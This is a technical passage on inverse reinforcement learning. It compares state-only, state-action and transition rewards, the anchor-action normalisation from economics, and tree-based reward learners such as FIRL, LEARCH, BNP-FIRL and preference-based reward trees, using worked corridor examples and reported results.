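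Random dynamics cause another problem because the relation requires an average over possible next states, while a recording usually contains only one next state for each step. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* shows that squaring an estimate based on a single next state adds γ² times the variance of V(s'), and more data does not remove the error. A program that computes IQ-Learn's squared penalty this way would therefore favour Q-values that vary little between possible next states, whether or not the expert's Q-values do.

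### Why a state-only reward breaks the shortcut

An arbitrary table of Q-values almost never implies a state-only reward. The corridor has six Q-values, but a state-only reward has only three entries. The Q-values must therefore satisfy three equations, one per cell, that make the implied rewards for left and right equal. A learner that adjusts Q freely will violate these equations.

Garg and colleagues considered learning V(s) instead of Q, but the learner needs Q to compute its policy. They changed the objective so that it still takes states from the expert's demonstrations but draws actions from the learner's current policy, which stays fixed during each update of Q. Every action in a state then enters the objective in the same way, so the best reward is the same for all of them.

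The new objective doesn't use the expert's actions, so it also works with recordings that lack them. Using it does require knowing where the learner's actions would lead from the expert's states, which the demonstrations alone may not show. In a maze test, the learned reward was high on all sides of the goal, whichever direction the agent came from.

### Maximum-likelihood IRL works with either form

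Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, keep the reward as a separate function with parameters θ. They look for the θ whose soft-optimal policy makes the demonstrations most probable. To increase that probability, the learner follows the gradient

E_expert[Σ γ^t ∇r(s_t,a_t;θ)] − E_policy[Σ γ^t ∇r(s_t,a_t;θ)],

which raises the reward where the expert goes and lowers it where the learner's policy goes. Instead of finding the optimal policy again after every change to the reward, the method improves the policy by a single step, samples one trajectory from the expert and one from the policy, updates θ and repeats. Zeng and colleagues prove that about 1/ε² rounds bring the gradient close to zero, within a tolerance set by ε. For a neural network, that may be only a local optimum.

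This procedure is the same whatever inputs r takes, so a designer can learn a state-only reward by removing the action from the network's inputs. Zeng and colleagues recommend the state-only form for transfer and the state-action form for efficient imitation.

They criticise IQ-Learn for recovering rewards only indirectly, from approximate Q-values that need not satisfy the soft Bellman equation, and Zeng, Hong and Garcia (2024) repeat the criticism in *Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes in High-Dimensional State Space*. As stated, this is a little unfair, because any exact table of Q-values satisfies the equation for the reward it implies. But approximation errors matter, because the reward is a small difference between large numbers. An error of 1% in Q(2,right) changes the implied reward by about 0.12. With γ = 0.99, the values would be roughly ten times larger, and a 1%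 error would be about as large as the true reward in cell 3.

The current econirl software offers the same choice. Its *AIRL* implementation uses a state-only reward by default, and the documentation warns that the state-action option loses the transfer guarantee. For action-dependent rewards, the documentation directs users to other methods, including one that fixes some rewards in advance, as economists do.

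### How economists make a state-action reward unique

Economists use dynamic discrete choice models to study repeated decisions, such as when to replace a machine or enter a market. In these models, the agent maximises reward plus a random shock to each option, which the agent sees but the researcher does not. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* proves that when the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, these agents behave exactly like soft-optimal experts. No recording of states and actions could distinguish the two, so economists face the same ambiguity, with one free number per state.

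They usually solve this by assuming they know the reward of one action in every state, often zero. *Deep PQR* (2020) brought this "anchor action" into IRL. Its example is a firm that doesn't sell a product or doesn't enter a market, and so typically earns nothing.

Suppose an observer of the corridor assumes that going left pays zero. The soft Bellman equation for going left then contains only V and the expert's known probabilities:

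V(s) = γE[V(s') | s, left] − log π(left|s).

Going left from cell 1 leads back to cell 1, so V(1) = 0.9V(1) + 1.11, which gives 11.12. The other two values follow:

- V(2) = 0.9 × 11.12 + 1.90 = 11.91
- V(3) = 0.9 × 11.91 + 1.34 = 12.05.

The rewards for going right are then log π(right|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s')], which come to 0, 0.9 and 0.9 in cells 1, 2 and 3. The table compares this solution with the true reward, the solution under the opposite assumption that going right has zero reward, and the reward that IQ-Learn approaches under a weak penalty. All four rewards produce the same soft-optimal behaviour.

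| Cell and action | True reward | Left pays zero | Right pays zero | IQ-Learn, weak penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, left | 0 | 0 | −0.81 | −0.56 |
| 1, right | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.22 |
| 2, left | 0 | 0 | −1.71 | −0.94 |
| 2, right | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.07 |
| 3, left | 1 | 0 | −0.9 | −0.19 |
| 3, right | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.34 |

Assuming that going left gives zero reward is wrong only in cell 3, where an agent that goes left still gets a reward of 1 for having been there. That one error makes a preference for cell 3 look like a preference for going right in two cells. Assuming instead that going right gives zero reward produces the optimal policy's advantage, which failed when someone crossed the wires.

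*Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) describes a similar distortion for farmers who choose between corn and soybeans. If a researcher sets the payoff of soybeans to zero, the estimated payoff of corn is its true margin over soybeans plus a term that reflects how this year's crop affects next year's soybean payoff. If soybeans do worse after soybeans than after corn, the estimate overstates corn's margin over soybeans.

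Recent methods still rely on assumptions of this kind. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) learns state-action rewards from recorded data, but the reward for one action in each state must be known. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses a broader form of van der Laan and colleagues' condition. The average reward under some policy must be known in each state, but it need not be zero. The anchor assumption is the case where that policy always picks one action. If a separate dataset records rewards, researchers can estimate the average from it instead of assuming a value.

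### Which predictions survive the assumption

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* describes the anchor assumption as a normalisation rather than a restriction, because it rules out no behaviour. That is right as long as the environment stays the same. But economists usually estimate rewards to predict what people would do under a new policy, and some of these predictions depend on the anchor.

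In the corridor, the reward learned with the left action's reward fixed at zero equals the true reward minus W(s) plus γE[W(s')], where W(s) is the total discounted true reward from always going left, starting in s. The two terms involving W are potential shaping averaged over the old dynamics. Predictions from the learned reward remain correct after the dynamics change if these terms still cancel.

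It does cancel if the change adds a known amount to some rewards. Suppose a penalty of 0.5 is added for going right in cell 2. Under both the true reward and the anchored one, the soft-optimal expert then goes right there 81% of the time instead of 85%. Predictions of behaviour also stay correct if every reward is multiplied by the same number, or if an action is removed and the remaining actions lead where they did before.

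Scaling the rewards of only some actions is usually unsafe. Suppose the reward for going left is halved. Under the true reward, going left from cell 3 now gives 0.5 instead of 1, so the expert goes right there 81% of the time, up from 74%. The anchored reward for going left is zero, so halving it changes nothing and the predicted rate stays at 74%.

Changes in the dynamics are unsafe too. With the buttons crossed, an agent that maximises the anchored reward and starts in cell 1 shuttles between cells 1 and 2 forever, never entering cell 3. It presses right in cell 2 to collect 0.9, ends up in cell 1 and then returns to cell 2.

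Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, give a general test for whether a prediction depends on the missing information, using only the transition probabilities and a description of the change. They also show that other assumptions that make the reward unique amount to choosing values for one action's reward. A correct assumption can make a prediction succeed that would otherwise fail, but a wrong assumption that fits the behaviour equally well can't be detected from that behaviour.

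Kalouptsidi and colleagues tested this with data on how American landowners use their fields. An earlier model had set some of the costs of switching between uses to zero. Kalouptsidi and colleagues added land prices, which carry information about each state's value, and rejected that assumption. The old and new models predicted the same long-run response to higher crop returns, but they predicted responses in opposite directions to an increase in replanting costs, which is similar to a fertiliser tax.

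A reward can also predict behaviour correctly but get the change in the agent's value wrong. If every reward in the corridor doubles, the anchored reward predicts the new behaviour correctly, but it understates the gain in value for an agent in cell 3 by 1, because the doubling raises W(3) from 1 to 2.

*When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality* (2026) warns that an apparently unique answer may come from the normalisation rather than the model. In *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues (2026) instead report the whole range of answers that fit, and use mild assumptions to narrow it. Reporting a range seems more honest than reporting a single number when nobody knows the anchor action's true reward.

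### Rewards on pairs of states

If a video shows where the expert went but not which actions it took, a learner can still use a reward R(s,s') on pairs of consecutive states. Torabi, Warnell and Stone did this in 2018 with generative adversarial imitation from observation, a variant of GAIL whose discriminator takes s and s' as input instead of s and a. The learner has to find out by trial and error which of its own actions produce the expert's movements.

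A reward on pairs can express direction, for example by penalising every backward step along a one-way street. A car driving the wrong way passes through the same positions as one driving correctly, so a reward on position alone gives both the same score if they spend the same time in each place. If the state includes velocity, R(s) can also express direction.

In the original corridor, each button leads to a different cell, so the six possible pairs of current and next cell correspond exactly to the six state-action pairs. An observer can work out the missing actions, but faces the same ambiguity as before. Suppose a learner scores each pair by the log of the probability that the expert makes that move. After the wires cross, these scores still lead to cell 3 if they are attached to pairs of cells, like the shaped arrival rewards described earlier, but they fail if they are attached to buttons.

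This advantage is weaker when outcomes are random. On a floor where going right from cell 2 fails one time in five, an expert who presses right 85% of the time reaches cell 3 on only 68% of its steps from cell 2. The log-probability score for that move falls from −0.16 to −0.39, even though the expert presses right just as often. The score depends on the floor as well as the expert, so it becomes outdated if someone repairs the floor. Failed moves also leave the expert in cell 2 on 17% of those steps, which looks like a decision to wait.

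New dynamics can also create pairs that the learner has never seen. If someone builds a shortcut from cell 1 to cell 3, the demonstrations contain no example of that move, so the learned reward for it is a guess. A state-only reward avoids this problem because the expert has already visited both cells.

### Effort, smoothness and collisions

Effort is the clearest reason to include actions. Pushing against the wall in cell 3 and standing still there produce the same pair of states, so R(s,a) can represent a dislike of pushing, but R(s) and R(s,s') cannot. The true reward in the standard half-cheetah task is forward speed, calculated from the positions before and after each step, minus a penalty for the force used. But f-IRL came close to the expert's score on this task with a state-only reward, so the penalty may have little effect on the best way to run.

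A reward for smooth control must compare consecutive actions. For example, a passenger dislikes a sudden turn of the steering wheel, but a state-action reward can penalise it only if the state includes the previous action. If the recordings omit actions but the state includes velocity, a reward on pairs of consecutive states can instead penalise the sudden changes in velocity that the passenger feels. This reward doesn't measure the driver's effort.

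For collisions, the outcome matters more than the action. The same manoeuvre may end safely or in a crash, and R(s,a) can represent only the average reward over those outcomes, which is no longer correct if better brakes reduce the risk. A transition reward, or a reward on states that include whether the car has just crashed, keeps the penalty for a crash separate from its probability.

Demonstrations may contain little information about how bad collisions are, because good drivers rarely crash. They mostly show drivers slowing down, and a flexible state-action reward can fit this behavior by rewarding braking itself. A designer who already knows that collisions are bad can add a fixed penalty for them and let the learner infer the rest of the reward.

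## Regression trees fitted to demonstrations

After choosing what the reward may depend on, a designer still needs a function that turns those inputs into a number. A weighted sum works badly when features matter only in combination. Suppose a driver minds speeding only when a police car is nearby, so the reward should be −1 when both hold and 0 otherwise. The sum must give 0 for driving slowly on an empty road, so its constant term is 0. It must also give 0 for speeding on an empty road and for driving slowly past the police, so the weights on speeding and on police are both 0. The sum therefore gives 0 for speeding past the police, instead of −1.

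A regression tree represents this preference with two splits. The first separates states with a police car nearby from the rest, and the second divides the police states by whether the driver is speeding. This leaves three regions, called leaves, each with a single reward. The table compares the tree with the weighted sum, including a constant, that has the smallest total squared error:

| Police nearby | Speeding | True reward | Closest weighted sum | Tree |
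|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| no | yes | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |
| yes | no | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |
| yes | yes | −1 | −0.75 | −1 |

The error can change the learner's behaviour. A weighted sum has to give speeding the same reward next to a police car as on an empty road, even if the driver likes going fast only when no police are nearby. The learner therefore speeds past the police if the weight on speeding is positive, and drives slowly everywhere if it is negative. Adding a penalty for being near the police can encourage speeding there, because the quickest way to get away from a police car is to speed past it.

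A designer could add "speeding and police nearby" as a third feature. But 31 yes/no features form 465 such pairs, and more than 600 trillion conjunctions (combinations joined by "and") if these can be any length and include negations. Only a few are likely to matter, and the difficulty is finding them.

### How FIRL builds features

*Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) introduced FIRL, an algorithm that searches for these conjunctions with a regression tree. It takes the MDP without its reward, a set of demonstrations and a large collection of component features, which are simple properties of a state such as "in the right lane" or "a police car is at most two car lengths ahead". FIRL starts with no reward features and alternates between two steps.

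The optimisation step solves a quadratic program to find the reward in every state. The program minimises the squared distance between these rewards and a weighted sum of the current features, subject to linear constraints that make the expert's action the best one wherever the demonstrations show what the expert did.

Abbeel and Ng's method keeps to the given features and matches the expert's behaviour as closely as they allow. FIRL instead treats the behaviour as fixed and lets the reward depart from the features, because a large departure shows where the features are too coarse.

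The fitting step then builds a regression tree for these rewards, with the component features as the possible splits. At each node, it picks the split that leaves the least variation in reward within the two resulting groups. Each leaf becomes a feature for the next round, equal to 1 for states in that leaf and 0 elsewhere. The splits on the way to a leaf form a conjunction such as "police nearby and speeding". Because FIRL builds a new tree each round, it further splits regions that the old features explained badly and can merge old regions with similar rewards into one leaf.

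A tree could keep splitting until every state had its own leaf, so FIRL needs a stopping rule. Before it splits a group of states, it replaces their rewards with the group's average and solves the MDP. If the resulting policy still agrees with the demonstrations, the group becomes a leaf, so FIRL splits states only when doing so helps explain what the expert did.

Suppose the expert in the corridor goes right in every cell, and the component features are "in cell 2 or 3" and "in cell 3". Suppose the program also requires that going right always lead to a cell worth at least 1 more than going left would, which rules out the zero reward. In the first round there are no features, so the program finds the smallest rewards that satisfy the constraints, which are (−0.4, −0.3, 0.7).

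Averaging over all three cells would give each a reward of 0, which doesn't explain why the expert goes right, so the tree has to split. Splitting on "in cell 3" leaves almost no variation within the groups, because the other two cells' rewards, −0.4 and −0.3, are close. The agent still goes right everywhere if both are replaced with their average, −0.35, so cells 1 and 2 become one leaf and cell 3 the other.

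In the second round, the program can satisfy its constraints with a reward that fits these two features exactly. The reward in cell 3 only has to be at least 1.11 higher than the reward in the other two cells. The tree stays the same, and FIRL has found the true reward, (0, 0, 1), up to scale and an added constant.

FIRL returned this reward because it is biased toward small trees, which make few distinctions. An expert whose true reward was (0, 0.5, 1) would produce the same demonstrations, and FIRL would return the same two leaves. As with the penalty in Ng and Russell's linear program, part of the recovered reward comes from the method rather than the data. This bias is at least easy to state, and a designer can judge whether it suits the task.

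FIRL returns both the reward and the features. Levine and colleagues point out that the features can be used to transfer the reward to any new environment where the component features are defined. A rule about police cars, for example, doesn't depend on where the police cars were on the training road.

### Lawful and outlaw drivers on a new road

Levine and colleagues tested this kind of transfer on a simulated three-lane highway, where the agent could drive at speeds from 1 to 4. Both expert policies drove fast, but the "lawful" driver did not speed in the right lane and the "outlaw" driver slowed down near police cars. Both rules are conjunctions, one of speed and lane and the other of speed and proximity to police. The component features also included many distractors irrelevant to the driver's rule.

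Levine and colleagues compared FIRL with Abbeel and Ng's method and with maximum margin planning (MMP), which searches for a weighted sum under which the expert's path scores better than every other path by a margin. They tested the learned policies on a stretch of highway that was not used for training. They report the percentage of actions mispredicted, the distance between the policy's feature expectations and the expert's, and the average speed.

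| Method | Lawful: mispredicted | Lawful: feature distance | Lawful: speed | Outlaw: mispredicted | Outlaw: feature distance | Outlaw: speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0% | 0 | 2.410 | 0% | 0 | 2.375 |
| FIRL | 22.9% | 0.025 | 2.314 | 24.2% | 0.027 | 2.376 |
| MMP | 27.0% | 0.111 | 1.068 | 27.2% | 0.096 | 1.056 |
| Abbeel and Ng | 38.6% | 0.202 | 1.054 | 39.3% | 0.164 | 1.055 |
| Random baseline | 42.7% | 0.220 | 1.053 | 41.4% | 0.184 | 1.053 |

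For the lawful driver, FIRL's percentage of mispredicted actions is only about four points lower than MMP's, but the other two measures differ much more. FIRL's feature distance is less than a third of MMP's, and FIRL drives at nearly the expert's speed, while both linear methods drive at little more than speed 1. The percentage of mispredicted actions is a poor guide to how similar the driving is, because an agent can often choose a different action from the expert's, for instance by changing lanes a moment later, and still drive in much the same way.

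The crawling looks like what the two-feature example predicts, since a weighted sum can't make speed attractive in some places and unattractive in others. But the distractors could also have caused it, and the results above don't distinguish between the two explanations. Testing a method that can represent conjunctions but doesn't select features would help.

### Boosting: trees that separate the expert's path from the planner's

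Ratliff and colleagues had already developed such a method in 2006. Their MMPBoost starts with a linear reward and adds features by boosting, which combines many simple predictors, each correcting the errors of those before it. In each round, it finds the best path under the current reward and trains a classifier, typically a small decision tree, to distinguish the states on that path from those on the expert's. The classifier then becomes a new feature.

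Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell, in *Learning to Search*, later developed this idea into a simpler family of algorithms called LEARCH. These algorithms learn costs for state-action pairs and rely on a path planner such as A*, which finds the cheapest route through a graph. Each round has four steps:

- compute the cost of every state-action pair from its features
- find the cheapest path between the endpoints of each demonstration
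- label the pairs on the planned path +1 and those on the expert's path −1
- fit a regression function, such as a tree, to these labels and add a multiple of it to the logarithm of the cost.

This raises the cost of the planner's path and lowers the cost of the expert's. Changing the logarithm of the cost keeps the cost positive, as A* requires. For example, lowering the log-cost by 0.69 halves the cost, and repeating this step never brings it to zero.

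Suppose the planner speeds everywhere, while the expert speeds everywhere except next to a police car. Away from the police car, the labels +1 and −1 cancel. Near it, speeding gets +1 and driving slowly gets −1. A tree with two splits fits these labels perfectly, so the method can learn the conjunction of speeding and being near a police car without being given it as a feature.

Before it runs the planner in training, LEARCH also lowers the cost of state-action pairs that the expert did not use, which makes the expert's path harder to recover. Suppose the expert's path costs 10 and a rival path, with three steps that the expert did not take, costs 10.5. With a discount of 1 for each of those steps, the rival costs 7.5 and the planner chooses it. Learning continues until the expert's undiscounted cost is more than 3 below the rival's, which leaves a margin for error on new terrain. In practice,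 Ratliff and colleagues usually let the discount grow gradually with distance from the expert's path.

LEARCH needs only a planner and an off-the-shelf regression method, and it doesn't have to assign a reward to every state separately. It has been used for legged locomotion, for planning a robot hand's grasps, and for an off-road vehicle that drove hundreds of kilometres through natural terrain. FIRL has no comparable record on real robots.

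Levine and colleagues ran the older MMPBoost on their highway task, with decision trees of depth 5. MMPBoost doesn't select features, so they also tried two versions that started with a single feature and could add others through the trees. Version S started with the indicator for speed 1, and version L with the indicator for the middle lane.

| Method | Lawful: mispredicted | Lawful: feature distance | Lawful: speed | Outlaw: mispredicted | Outlaw: feature distance | Outlaw: speed |
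|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMPBoost | 27.2% | 0.113 | 1.068 | 26.7% | 0.090 | 1.056 |
| MMPBoost S | 24.1% | 0.088 | 2.410 | 24.8% | 0.073 | 2.538 |
| MMPBoost L | 25.6% | 0.086 | 1.503 | 25.6% | 0.067 | 1.795 |

Standard MMPBoost does no better than MMP, although its trees can represent both drivers' rules. So limited expressiveness probably wasn't the only reason the linear methods failed on this road. The distractors were also a serious problem.

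Version S matches the lawful driver's average speed exactly but sometimes speeds in the right lane, and its outlaw driver often speeds past police cars. Its starting feature also gave it an advantage, because Levine and colleagues chose it knowing that the other methods tended to get stuck at speed 1. Its feature distance was still about three times FIRL's.

They attribute the failure to each classifier using only the states on two paths. With enough irrelevant features, some will separate the two paths by accident. For example, suppose each path has four states that the other lacks, and there are 100 irrelevant features, each on or off at random in every state. The chance that at least one of them separates the two sets of states perfectly is 54%. FIRL's optimisation, by contrast, covers the whole state space. If a split accidentally rewards motorcycles, the best policy changes wherever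 there are motorcycles, and it will often conflict with some other part of the demonstrations.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from one simulated highway and from the group that developed FIRL. The group did try a range of settings for MMPBoost, but it did not test LEARCH, which also learns from pairs of paths and so might have the same weakness when there are few demonstrations and many features.

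### What FIRL costs and where trees fit badly

FIRL's main practical limitation comes from its thoroughness. The quadratic program has an unknown reward for every state, so FIRL only works with a limited number of discrete states. For a robot arm with continuous joint angles, someone would first have to divide the states into cells. The stopping rule then solves the MDP again for each group of states that might become a leaf. The previous solution is usually a good starting point, but the method still needs known dynamics and many rounds of planning.

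A designer also has to supply the component features. This is easier than supplying the final reward features, because the designer can list "police nearby" and "speeding" without knowing that the reward depends on the combination. But if the list leaves out police cars, no tree can recover the outlaw's rule.

The constraints assume that the expert is optimal, so one recorded mistake can conflict with the rest of the demonstrations. In *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, the same three researchers criticised earlier feature-construction methods for assuming optimal behaviour and replaced the tree with a smoother, probabilistic model of the reward.

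Trees have hard boundaries, including those that *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) fits to comparisons between trajectories. If a split separates police cars at most two lengths away from those farther off, the penalty for speeding disappears abruptly at the third length. A tree needs about six leaves to represent a driver who relaxes gradually over six lengths, while a weighted sum would need one weight on distance.

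Trees also handle simple sums badly. If each of ten yes/no features adds its own amount to the reward, a weighted sum needs ten weights, but a tree may need a separate leaf for each of the 1,024 combinations. Binaryworld, the grid that Wulfmeier and colleagues used, is difficult for a related reason: the reward depends on how many of nine cells are blue, and the smallest tree that can distinguish four, five and any other number has 420 leaves. A tree is therefore a poor choice when many small considerations add up, though it works well when the expert follows a few rules with exceptions.

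### BNP-FIRL: conjunctions that can overlap

*Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2013) also uses conjunctions, but without a tree. Every state belongs to exactly one leaf of a tree, whereas in the paper's method, BNP-FIRL, a state can satisfy several conjunctions at once, and its reward is the sum of their weights. A reward that adds up ten separate features therefore needs only ten conjunctions, each with a single component.

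The learner doesn't know in advance how many conjunctions there are or what they contain, so Choi and Kim define a prior, which gives the probability of each set of conjunctions before the learner has seen any demonstrations. They base it on the Indian buffet process, in which diners choose dishes from an endless buffet. The component features are the diners and the conjunctions are the dishes.

The prior puts the first component feature in a random number of conjunctions. Each later feature is more likely to be added to conjunctions that already contain many earlier features, and it may also start a few new ones. A coin flip determines whether each feature enters a conjunction as it is or negated. The prior has an on-off switch for each component feature, which can remove a distractor from every conjunction at once. One parameter controls the expected number of conjunctions, and two others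 control how many component features they use.

The learner assumes a Boltzmann expert and combines the prior with the probability of the demonstrations. Since it can't check every possible set of conjunctions, it makes small random changes, such as adding a feature to a conjunction or altering a weight, and favours those that raise this combined probability. The search takes a lot of computation because each change to the reward requires new optimal Q-values. With 31 component features and four conjunctions, one pass through all the possible changes can involve about 300 such calculations.

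Choi and Kim tested the method on objectworld, a 32-by-32 grid with coloured objects scattered over it. The agent receives a reward of 1 in cells within distance 3 of the first colour and distance 2 of the second, −2 in cells near the first colour but not the second, and 0 elsewhere. With four colours, there are 128 component features, each recording whether the nearest object of a given colour is closer than a given distance.

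In one example, BNP-FIRL explained the expert's behaviour with four conjunctions, whereas FIRL used 21 features. The two conjunctions with the largest weights were the true rules, with 8.61 for being near both colours and −11.53 for being near only the first. The other two involved a third colour, which has nothing to do with the true reward. One of them lowers the reward by another 7.29 in cells near only the first colour when an object of the third colour is closer than 9. The penalty in those cells is then about 2.2 times the reward for being near both colours, close to the true ratio of 2. Farther from the third colour, the ratio is only about 1.2. A reader can spot this error at once because the conjunctions are explicit. Spotting it in a neural network would be much harder.

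Choi and Kim measured how much value an agent lost by following the learned reward instead of the true one, both on the training grids and on new ones. BNP-FIRL lost less value than FIRL, and they attribute this mainly to the overlapping conjunctions. It also lost less when the expert acted at random a fifth of the time, perhaps because the Boltzmann model of the expert allows for mistakes.

Choi and Kim also ran both methods on a simulated highway, where the expert, much like the outlaw driver, avoided speeds 3 and 4 within distance 2 of a police car. FIRL did not find good features there, and its reward looked very different from the true one, which is surprising after its success on a similar road. In this version, attempts to change speed or lane failed 30% of the time, and the learner saw 200 steps of driving, but it isn't clear whether either fact explains the result. They also scored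 the resulting policy's value rather than its speed or feature expectations. At the least, FIRL's results on the original highway don't reliably predict how it does on other roads.

Choi and Kim's last experiment used GPS records of 500 trips by ten San Francisco taxis, on a map with 20,531 road segments. The component features described each segment, including its speed limit and number of lanes, and the angle of the turn the driver took. The turn angle is part of the action, so the learned reward depended on actions as well as states. All the trips shared the same conjunctions and weights even though their destinations differed, which separates where a driver is going from which roads the driver likes. Choi and Kim report that the method predicted the drivers' behaviour with high accuracy.

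### Feature selection without component features

Continuous control tasks usually provide state variables, such as positions and speeds, but no list of component features. In *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki (2024) generate candidate features by taking powers and products of these variables.

Position alone could not express a preference for the middle of the corridor, but position minus its square can, because it is 0, 0.25 and 0 in the three cells. For yes/no features, the product of "speeding" and "police nearby" is 1 only when both hold, so a second-degree polynomial can include the conjunction that the driver example needs. A policy that matches the expert's expectations for a variable and its square also has the same mean and variance for that variable.

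With 17 state variables, there are 170 candidate terms of degree one or two, and 1,139 once terms of degree three are included. Baimukashev and colleagues choose among them by how strongly each feature's total along a trajectory correlates with the trajectory's probability. This fits the maximum-entropy model, in which trajectories with higher total reward are more probable, so a feature that the expert cares about should tend to vary with that probability. The recovered rewards captured the expert's policy in several non-linear control tasks.

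Testing for correlation takes less computation than FIRL's test, because it doesn't require solving the MDP again for each candidate. But it could be misleading. If a car's engine noise rises with its speed, noise will be correlated with the probability of a trajectory whether or not the driver cares about it. The mistake would become apparent in a new car with a quiet engine.

*Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (2024) also builds rewards from a small number of non-linear functions of the state. The method needs only the states from the expert's trajectories, not component features or human rankings of behaviour. It was designed for continuous systems with many state variables, where FIRL's program, which has one reward per state, would be unworkable. The paper presents its short, explicit rewards as an alternative to neural networks, which are harder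 to inspect and amend.

How readable such a reward is depends on its terms. "Police nearby and speeding" needs no explanation, but the product of a knee angle and the square of a hip velocity is hard to understand, even though it is explicit. Polynomials can also take extreme values outside the range of the demonstrations. In the corridor, position minus position squared is −90 at position 10, while a tree would return one of its existing leaf values there.

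Both methods rely on state variables that are already meaningful. Powers and products of joint angles may well describe how a robot should move, but the same functions of the pixels in a camera image are unlikely to distinguish a police car from a taxi.

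## Reward trees learned from preferences between trajectories

FIRL and LEARCH fit trees to demonstrations. Later work on reward trees has mostly used comparisons, in which a person watches two trajectories and says which is better. The person doesn't need to be able to perform the task. Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023), in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning*, apply this approach to flying fast jets, where experts recognise good handling but cannot always say what makes it good.

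Comparisons can also reveal things about a reward that demonstrations cannot. Suppose a person judges a recording by adding up its rewards without discounting. Potential shaping changes that total by Φ(last state) − Φ(first state), so it can change which of two recordings the person prefers, even though it never changes what an optimal expert does. But people may also consider what seems about to happen next, as Bewley and Lecue (2022) acknowledge in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*. If a person adds the value of the last state to the total, shaping no longer affects their preference between recordings that start in the same state.

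### Dividing a trajectory's score among its steps

Preferences compare whole trajectories but rewards apply to single steps, so Bewley and Lecue's method starts by giving each trajectory a score. Each preference label is a probability, between 10% and 90%, that one trajectory is better than the other. Under Thurstone's model of comparative judgement, a label of 90% means the two scores differ by 1.28, because 90% of a standard normal distribution lies below 1.28. A label of 50% means the scores are equal. The method uses least squares to find the scores that best fit all the labels.

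Nobody knows in advance which steps made a trajectory good, so the method spreads its score evenly. If trajectory i has score μᵢ and T steps, each step gets μᵢ/T. A leaf's reward r is the average over the steps that fall in it, and its variance v measures how much those steps disagree:

r = Σ Nᵢ(μᵢ/T) / Σ Nᵢ

v = Σ Nᵢ(μᵢ/T − r)² / Σ Nᵢ,

where Nᵢ is the number of steps that trajectory i spends in the leaf.

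Like FIRL, the program chooses each split to reduce the total squared error as much as possible, which an ordinary regression-tree program can do. After the tree reaches 100 leaves, the program undoes the splits one by one and keeps the tree that best predicts the labels, with a penalty of 0.01 for each leaf.

### Two trajectories and two leaves

Suppose trajectory A visits cells 1, 2, 3, 3 and 3 of the corridor, trajectory B visits cells 1, 1, 2, 1 and 1, and a person prefers A with a label of 90%. The scores are 0.64 and −0.64, so each step of A gets 0.13 and each step of B gets −0.13. Splitting off cell 3 reduces the squared error by 43%, compared with 36% for splitting off cell 1, so the program chooses cell 3:

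| Leaf | Steps from A | Steps from B | Reward | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Cells 1 and 2 | 2 | 5 | −0.05 | 0.013 |

The tree correctly gives cell 3 the higher reward. But under these rewards, A's total is 0.55 higher than B's instead of 1.28, because A's first two steps get as much credit as its last three. Solving for the two rewards that reproduce the scores exactly would give 0.30 and −0.13. Bewley and Lecue tried this and rejected it because it gave extreme rewards to leaves that only very good or very bad trajectories had visited, even if only for a single step.

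The variances help to predict the labels. The difference of 0.55 has a standard deviation of 0.35, so the tree predicts that A is better with probability 94%, close to the label of 90%. The variances also help to choose the next comparison. The method favours trajectories with a high value for the mean score plus two standard deviations, so that people can correct overrated ones.

However, the variance measures disagreement between trajectories, not lack of data. Cell 3 has zero variance because only one trajectory visited it, so the zero does not mean that its reward is certain. A posterior over rewards would also account for the lack of data.

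The learned reward also depends on which trajectories are compared. If B had stayed in cell 1 throughout, the best split would separate cell 1 from cells 2 and 3, which would both get a reward of 0.13. An agent could then move back and forth between them forever and collect as much as if it stayed in cell 3. Researchers call it causal confusion when a learner rewards something that merely accompanies success. A comparison with a trajectory that turns back at cell 2 would help, but more labels for the same pair would not.

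### Comparisons from people

Bewley and Lecue tested the method on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, landing a spacecraft, crossing a maze to reach food, and driving a car to a goal. With about 600 synthetic labels, generated from the true reward, agents trained on the trees matched agents trained on the true reward in two tasks and did slightly worse in the other two.

They then asked 62 people to compare ten pairs of videos for each task. The resulting rewards worked for the pendulum and the spacecraft but not for the maze or the car. In the maze, most of the recorded trajectories that reached the upper third went on to the food, so the tree gave a high reward to that entire area, and the agent often stopped short of the food.

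The car's tree contained stranger rules for when the car was far from the goal. One penalised leaving a narrow corridor straight ahead of the starting point. The car always started facing right, so most successful trajectories had reached goals on that side by driving straight ahead. Another rule rewarded facing away from the goal while inside the corridor. Cars that drove directly at a distant goal often got stuck on obstacles, while successful ones first turned away to get around them. Bewley and Lecue could work out these explanations because the rules were explicit. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) describes a method meant to prevent such errors by collecting people's reasons along with their preferences.

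Another remedy is to collect comparisons while the agent is learning. In a test where one of the researchers made all the comparisons, the spacecraft's tree at first rewarded being near the ground at any speed, and the agent crashed. Spreading the same number of comparisons over 190 episodes instead of 100 gave the researcher time to object to the crashes. The new tree penalised fast descents, and the agent landed softly.

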